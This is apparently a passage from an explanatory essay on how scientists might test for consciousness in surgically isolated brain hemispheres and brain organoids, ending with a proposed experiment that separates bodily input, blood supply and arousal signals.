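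A low score from a damaged hemisphere would be harder to interpret, since half a cortex might produce simpler responses just because it has fewer parts. The spectral exponent partly avoids this problem because it compares slow activity with fast activity instead of measuring the total. But strong slow waves can also occur in people who are conscious, such as awake children with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome.

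Scalp recordings can also miss activity in a small area. During episodes such as sleepwalking, electrodes inside the brain have shown patches of cortex that were active as if awake while the rest was asleep. An isolated hemisphere might have such patches too. But in the one case Colombo and colleagues mention, recordings from inside an isolated part of a frontal lobe showed even less activity than in ordinary sleep. Long silences alternated with short bursts, as in very deep anaesthesia.

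Both Colombo's and Bauer's teams suggest measuring how isolated hemispheres respond to magnetic pulses. We would learn more from this than from another scan of resting networks, but the pulses might set off seizures in tissue prone to them. Where a pathway for smell remains, researchers could also test whether the isolated cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells. A difference would show that the cortex still processes information, though people can process smells without being aware of them.

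The tests are least reliable for organoids. *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that scientists have kept human brain organoids growing for five years, and that some produce waves resembling the EEG of premature babies. But organoids have never had a body or senses, and their activity may be organised quite differently from a brain's. A test that works on adults could therefore indicate consciousness in an organoid that has none, or fail to detect it in one that is conscious.

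Even a reliable test of this kind would show only that there was some experience. To find out what it was like, researchers would need to match patterns of brain activity to particular experiences, as they have begun to do with dreams. They learn these patterns from people who can describe what they see, and the patterns might differ in a brain that had been isolated for a long time.

### How to separate the body from arousal

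Bayne and colleagues suggest performing hemispherotomies on animals and sparing the visual input in some of them. If the cortex still produced slow waves while receiving signals from the eyes, the loss of sensory input would not be their main cause. The surgery would be difficult because signals from the eyes reach the cortex through the thalamus. Surgeons would have to leave that route intact while cutting the ones that control arousal.

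A fuller experiment would change one thing at a time and measure the cortex's response to pulses at every stage. Researchers could do this by combining methods that already exist, at least in rough form.

| Preparation | Contact with body and world through nerves | Source of blood | Arousal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain in its own body, with the nerves blocked | No | The body | Yes |
| Whole brain on a machine | No | The machine | Yes |
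| Isolated hemisphere | No | The body | No |
| Isolated hemisphere with stimulation | No | The body | Artificial |

If the brain's responses stayed as complex as in wakefulness while its nerves were blocked, but became simple once it was on the machine, the likely cause would be poor life support, not the loss of sensation or action. If they stayed complex on the machine too, the brain would need neither its own body nor signals from one to stay in a wakeful state. If stimulation then restored complex responses in an isolated hemisphere, the lack of arousal signals would explain most of what Colombo and colleagues found.

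If a machine kept an isolated brain's responses complex, that would count against enactivists who think consciousness requires interaction with a world, to the extent that complex responses are a good sign of consciousness. An enactivist could still say that the machine had become a new body, but it would only be managing the blood, and the brain would have no senses or limbs.

The experiment would be most informative, and hardest to justify, if the brain were awake and had no anaesthetic. Some patients under ketamine have been terrified while they lay still. An isolated animal brain might also be terrified, and it would have no way to show it.
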